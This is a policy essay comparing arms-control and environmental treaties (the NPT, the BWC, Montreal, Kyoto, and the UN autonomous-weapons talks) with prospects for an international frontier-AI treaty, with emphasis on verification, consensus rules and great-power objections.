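The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) divides states into two classes, which still causes trouble. It counts a state as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a device before 1 January 1967. That includes China, which first tested in 1964, but excludes India. Many governments accepted the inequality because they expected disarmament to end it. They extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, and the five nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons. The review conference of May 2026 ended without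 agreement, like those of 2015 and 2022. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran, but according to Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, parties also remain divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

Developing countries already worry that an AI treaty would lock in today's leaders in AI in the same way. The nuclear case suggests that many governments would still sign if they got something valuable in return, but that they would be unwise to accept a promise of later equality that sets no date.

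### The Biological Weapons Convention and a ban without inspectors

In 1947 Gromyko argued for banning the bomb first and working out controls later, and he cited the existing ban on using poison gas and germs in war. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 roughly followed this course. Its parties promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but they did not create an inspectorate. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

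President Nixon had made the convention easier to negotiate by renouncing American biological weapons in 1969. His advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and might tempt poorer countries to build their own. The Soviet Union had wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1971 it agreed to deal with biological ones separately. Because the ban came without inspections, the Soviet Union gave up very little by accepting it. The convention took effect in 1975, with the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union as its depositaries, and almost every state has since joined.

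By then the Soviet government had created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug and vaccine organisation that secretly developed weapons. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the full scale of the programme became clear only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

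Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's renunciation and assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had in fact destroyed its stockpile, but without inspections it could not convincingly prove this. A ban that nobody can check may therefore fail to reassure a country even when its rival obeys it.

Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add inspections, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss a determined cheat while exposing the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. The first concern was reasonable, because a fermenter used to make vaccine can later be used to make anthrax. Small AI training runs and copied models would be nearly as hard to police, so a ban on particular AI capabilities without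 a way to check compliance would probably fare no better.

The convention has still done some good. It gives governments a legal reason to refuse to help a weapons programme, and hardly any state now claims a right to have one. But the United States gave up weapons it did not much want, whereas both leading AI countries expect great military and economic value from frontier AI.

### The ozone and climate conventions

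A framework convention of the kind Singapore has suggested for AI can lead to strong or weak rules, as two environmental treaties show. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer because they feared that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that blocks harmful sunlight. The convention mostly committed them to research and cooperation. Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their CFC consumption by 1999. They signed before scientists had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole.

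Cost explains much of the difference between this success and the climate treaties. *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, a 2007 article by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, compared official and academic estimates of each protocol's costs and benefits for the United States. Montreal would cost the country about $21 billion and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing skin cancer. Even if no other country cut its CFCs, the United States would gain about $1.4 trillion. Kyoto would cost it about $325 billion and bring only about $12 billion in benefits. These estimates depend on contested assumptions, and many economists now think the climate estimates are too low, but they show why American leaders saw the two protocols so differently.

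DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had opposed regulation for years. It came to support international limits in 1986, partly because it expected American rules anyway and wanted its European competitors to face limits too. It could also hope to sell the substitutes. China and India initially stayed out of the Montreal Protocol because they wanted cheap refrigerators. The protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, and in 1990 the parties created a fund to pay developing countries' compliance costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every UN member did.

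Diplomats also made the protocol easy to tighten. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a large majority can vote for faster cuts in gases the protocol already covers, and the new schedule binds every party without another ratification. In 1990 the parties decided to eliminate the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Governments accepted this procedure for a narrow list of chemicals they were already learning to replace, but they might not accept it for AI capability thresholds.

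The climate convention of 1992 had a similar structure, but the protocol that followed it, agreed in Kyoto in 1997, was much weaker. It required developed countries to cut their emissions by about 5 per cent from 1990 levels by 2008–2012 and set no targets for developing countries. Five months before the final talks, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against signing any treaty on such terms. President Clinton signed anyway but never asked the Senate to ratify the protocol, and President Bush abandoned it in 2001, when the United States was the world's largest emitter.

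Kyoto could take effect only if countries responsible for 55 per cent of developed countries' 1990 emissions ratified it. Without the United States, that threshold could not be met unless Russia ratified. Russia did so in 2004, after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. Canada withdrew in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target. By then China emitted more than the United States but still had no target. China and the United States both joined the 2015 Paris Agreement, which lets each government choose its own target and has no penalty for missing it.

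Compulsory testing looks more like the Montreal Protocol, because it is fairly cheap and Americans would benefit from safer American models even if China did nothing. A long halt looks more like the Kyoto Protocol, at least to an American government that doubts the danger, because the United States would give up a great deal for a benefit that depends on other countries halting too. AI also has no obvious equivalent of the substitutes for CFCs, since a company that gives up a more capable model has no harmless one to sell that does the same work.

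### Whether the comparison with AI holds

Scholars disagree most about the nuclear cases. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argue that the technologies are too different. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* gives three reasons. AI is useful almost everywhere, while nuclear technology matters in world politics mainly because of the bomb. Nuclear weapons need scarce plutonium or enriched uranium, but chips have substitutes and smugglers already move them. Even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI gradually becomes more valuable. The article recommends building on bodies that set standards for aviation, medicines and telecommunications.

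*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that atomic bombs are expensive and hard to hide, while weaponised AI will probably be cheap and easy to hide, and that governments do not want anything as elaborate as the IAEA. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) similarly argued that AI development is spread across too many companies and countries to be tightly controlled. It recommended norms of responsible behaviour and the study of cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons.

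These objections are strong against a treaty covering all AI but weaker against one limited to frontier training, which only a few companies can afford. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can confirm, and that AI has no comparable test for whether a model will do harm. But inspectors can count chips and measure electricity. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, therefore borrows from START I, the 1991 treaty under which American and Soviet inspectors made hundreds of visits to each other's sites in the first few years. The draft also follows arms control practice by forbidding interference with the satellites and other national means that parties use to monitor one another.

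Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and concluded that many of their arguments do not depend on the two technologies being alike. Failures can also be instructive, and that of the Baruch Plan illustrates the risk of asking a rival to accept permanent inferiority. This is a fair defence of studying the history, but it gives less support to politicians who propose an "IAEA for AI", since they usually mean the agency as a template.

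Private ownership of AI companies is a smaller obstacle to a treaty than critics suggest. Governments built the first nuclear weapons, whereas companies build frontier AI, but private companies also made the CFCs restricted by the Montreal Protocol. States regulated those companies through domestic law, and it helped that DuPont dropped its opposition to limits. AI companies are richer and matter more to their governments' military plans, so they would be harder to regulate over their objections.

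The lack of an agreed line between safe and dangerous AI is a more serious problem. Nuclear inspectors have a threshold of eight kilograms of plutonium and ozone negotiators had a list of gases, but nobody can name the point at which a model becomes too capable. Röhrlich cautions in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the nuclear line was never as clear as people remember. Most proliferation crises centered on disagreements about where peaceful use ended, and states adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. AI negotiators could likewise settle on an imperfect threshold, such as a limit on computing power, as long as they could revise it.

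Negotiators of an AI treaty would need to work faster than most of their predecessors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than two decades after Hiroshima, and the Kyoto Protocol took over seven years to come into force after it was adopted. The Montreal Protocol took effect less than four years after the Vienna Convention was adopted, but even that would be slow for frontier AI, and the ozone negotiators had better evidence and a problem that was cheaper to fix.

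Once a country can survive a nuclear attack and still destroy its enemy, more bombs add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious equivalent point for AI, and this may be the hardest difference to negotiate around. Boudreaux and colleagues therefore think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like. In a proposal that Hatz reviews, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that such a balance could come from each side's ability to sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It would work only if each government could detect a rival's project in time and attack it without starting a war, and neither Washington nor Beijing can be confident of that.

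## The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed limits on one use of AI, autonomous weapons, at the UN in Geneva since 2014. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. The talks are the nearest thing to a trial run for binding UN rules on frontier AI, because the United States, China and Russia all take part and already belong to a treaty that new rules could build on. In November 2026 the participants still could not agree to start negotiating binding rules.

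### A framework convention that works by consensus

Governments adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1980. It is a framework convention, the kind of treaty Singapore has suggested for AI. The convention itself restricts no weapons, but its parties have added five protocols on particular ones, including landmines, incendiary weapons and lasers designed to blind people. Each state that joins the convention must also join at least two protocols. The 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel.

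Although the parties decide by consensus, they banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had come to rely on them. They also adopted a binding protocol in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions, contrary to Guardian reporting, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), that they have made no new law on weapons in 30 years. But they have not banned another type of weapon since the lasers. A framework convention on AI could get stuck in the same way unless its founders let a majority adopt protocols.

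Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts. At the 2021 Review Conference, the Red Cross and several campaign groups wanted treaty negotiations, but the parties agreed only to keep talking (Al Arabiya, *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots*, 2021). They told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022).

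In 2023 the parties asked the group of experts for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's Dutch chair called this a "carefully crafted formula" in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. An instrument can be a treaty or a voluntary code, so governments that disagreed about which to pursue could all accept the term "instrument". The experts then met for ten days a year. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to the disarmament monitors Reaching Critical Will.

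### Prohibit some weapons, regulate the rest

The experts worked on a two-tier draft that would ban some autonomous weapons and let states use the others under conditions. The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers any system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even if a person has described the target in advance. The definition would therefore include a drone that circles over an area and attacks any radar of a given type. Several armies already own such drones.

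The draft's first tier prohibits weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law of war. It also prohibits using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Most of this is already illegal. The second tier would add to existing law. Under it, states should limit the types of target a weapon can attack, where and for how long it can operate, and how many attacks it can make on its own. They should also ensure that it can be switched off in time and cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention.

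The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. On the last day, American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed from the draft, according to a Washington Post investigation described in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). One would have required people to review targets that AI had selected. Xinhua, citing the same investigation, reported that requirements for weapons to behave predictably and reliably were also removed. The American and Russian delegations each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

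Delegates assessed the report at a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The chair called it "a monumental result". Brazil regretted that the report no longer recognised the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Ireland said the group had also dropped legal reviews of weapons after they are modified.

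The lost provisions matter for frontier AI because evaluators similarly want civilian models to behave predictably and to be checked again after a major change. If governments will not promise this for their own weapons, they may be slow to accept foreign inspectors who demand it of their companies.

### What the Review Conference decided

The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. Fifty states, led by Ireland and including France and Germany, had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Russia held up the opening day with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries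 push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. It began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft on screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases were gone by half past three. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of the account comes from corridor talk, but it is consistent with the outcome.

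The parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate "an instrument" by consensus. They will decide afterwards whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward", but it is a small step from the task the parties gave the group five years earlier, which was to elaborate "possible measures".

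Supporters of a treaty were in the majority, though their number depends on how support is defined. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, including 66 of the convention's parties, just over half. During the conference, it counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

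### The votes in the General Assembly

Votes in the General Assembly show more clearly how many states are on each side. Austria led a resolution on autonomous weapons there in each of three years. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted as follows.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
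| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The full Assembly later adopted all three by similar margins. The resolutions called for reports, consultations and further work, so a vote for them was not necessarily a vote for a treaty. The United States voted in favour twice under President Biden and against under President Trump, which suggests that American consent to international rules on AI can change with an election.

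In October 2023, António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Mirjana Spoljaric, asked governments to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. They repeated the appeal in August 2026, warning that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line", as The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* reported. Governments missed the deadline without having started negotiations. On 24 November, Guterres again asked them to launch negotiations urgently, according to Xinhua.

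### The objections, and how well they stand up

Russia mainly argues that the law of war already covers these weapons. Its delegate told a September meeting that there was no convincing case for further restrictions. The United States prefers voluntary norms and national controls, and told the same meeting that governments needed several more years to work out how existing law applies. Israel also opposes binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Its delegate stressed in September that the experts' report left open what kind of instrument might follow.

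Existing law forbids attacks on civilians and requires commanders to take precautions, but it doesn't specify how long a drone may hunt on its own, or over how large an area. Austria worries that each country will answer such questions differently. The convention's history also counts against the objection, because the parties banned blinding lasers by name even though the law of war already prohibited unnecessary suffering.

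A government can change its national controls without anyone else's agreement. A 2023 Pentagon directive contains safeguards similar to some deleted in Geneva. In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, and by late September the government had not published the new version, Xinhua reported.

Russia adds that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. This is possible, because a drone that recognises an ambulance could break off an attack that a frightened soldier would have carried out. But the drone would have to be reliable, and Russia helped remove the reliability requirement from the text.

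India objects to the timing, saying that the technology is still changing, that a framework should not impede legitimate research or stigmatise new technology, and that countries "inhabit different security realities". For years governments could also say that they had no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. That argument weakened in September, when they agreed on a working definition, which the American delegate welcomed as something that had "long eluded us". Delay also makes limits harder to agree on. States banned blinding lasers when few soldiers would miss them, but every year of war gives armies more reason to keep autonomous drones.

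The fear that an enemy would ignore the rules is harder to answer. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. Verification would be very difficult, because a software update can allow a drone that needed an operator's approval to attack without it. An inspector who examined the drone might learn nothing useful. The largest AI training runs would be easier to check.

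### The case for a treaty

The ICRC argues in its *Advocacy paper* that people who use an autonomous weapon will probably not know exactly who or what it will strike, so they may be unable to make the judgements that the law of war requires. For example, a machine may fail to detect that a soldier is wounded and has become a protected person. If it kills him, prosecutors may struggle to show that any individual intended his death.

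The ICRC and the UN want states to ban outright both weapons whose effects the operator cannot foresee and weapons that target people, according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The second ban rests partly on the moral claim that a machine should not decide to kill a human being, however accurate it is. A government that cares only about the number of civilian deaths can reasonably reject that claim, which is probably one reason this ban is not in the experts' text.

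Supporters also make a practical argument that applies to frontier AI. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, said that the technology is becoming more accessible and will affect many more countries than the few leading its development, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). He wanted rules that would also assure states that restraint will not harm their security. The experts' text contains no verification system that could provide that assurance.

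### What the war in Ukraine changed

When the talks began in 2014, autonomous weapons were mostly a future concern. Since 2022, Russia and Ukraine have both used AI to help drones find and attack targets, largely because each side jams the radio link between the other's drones and their pilots. A drone that can steer itself over the last few hundred metres may still hit its target after losing the signal.

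It is less clear whether either side has used weapons that choose their targets entirely on their own. Swissinfo reported that the UN and the ICRC could not confirm this year that anyone had ever used a fully autonomous weapon. Activists say armed drones that can strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

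The war has helped both sides of the argument in Geneva. Campaigners can point to real weapons as a sign that time is running out, while generals can argue that an army without those weapons will lose. A country that is at war, or expects to be, has little interest in giving up a weapon that works. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who said in May 2023 that many delegations' priority was human control, but that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different".

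The talks on autonomous weapons were too slow, even though they started before most armies had anything to lose from limits. This is a discouraging precedent for frontier AI, where states already have a lot at stake.

### A treaty without the major powers

Løvold and other campaigners now want to leave the consensus forum, as governments have done twice before. In 1996 the convention's parties agreed only to weak limits on landmines. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. In December 1997, 14 months after the invitation, 122 states signed the treaty. In 2006 the convention's parties failed to agree on negotiating a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Norway started separate talks, and governments adopted a treaty in 18 months.

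The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not joined the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but the bans still had effects. Members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. The treaties also influenced some outsiders. The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions stopped making them in 2016, partly because of political pressure and falling orders.

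The war in Ukraine has shown the limits of this approach. Russia has laid mines on a vast scale, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Casualties rose above 6,000 in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland have since left the mine treaty because they fear a Russian attack. Finland helped to launch the September Call eight months after its withdrawal took effect. Even a government that favours restraint may abandon limits that a dangerous neighbour never accepted.

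The General Assembly offers a middle route between the convention, which requires consensus, and a treaty negotiated only by willing states. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade, and a week later the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to three. China joined that treaty in 2020. Some governments that want rules on autonomous weapons still prefer to keep the talks in the convention. South Africa warned in September that moving them could deepen divisions, and Singapore said that a premature treaty without the most capable states "would not be the gold standard that the world requires".

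Moving the talks to a different forum would not by itself win over the major powers. In 2023 the Netherlands began a separate series of summits on military AI, which Just Security describes as an attempt to widen the discussion beyond autonomous weapons. These summits produce only voluntary declarations, yet the United States and China declined to sign this year's.

A treaty on autonomous weapons could still bind the many states that buy or assemble drones, and could discourage companies in those states from supplying parts. A treaty on frontier AI without the United States and China would have to rely mainly on access to its members' markets as leverage. Public shaming would probably be less effective than it was against landmines, because photographs showed children maimed by mines and rich armies could mostly do without the weapons.
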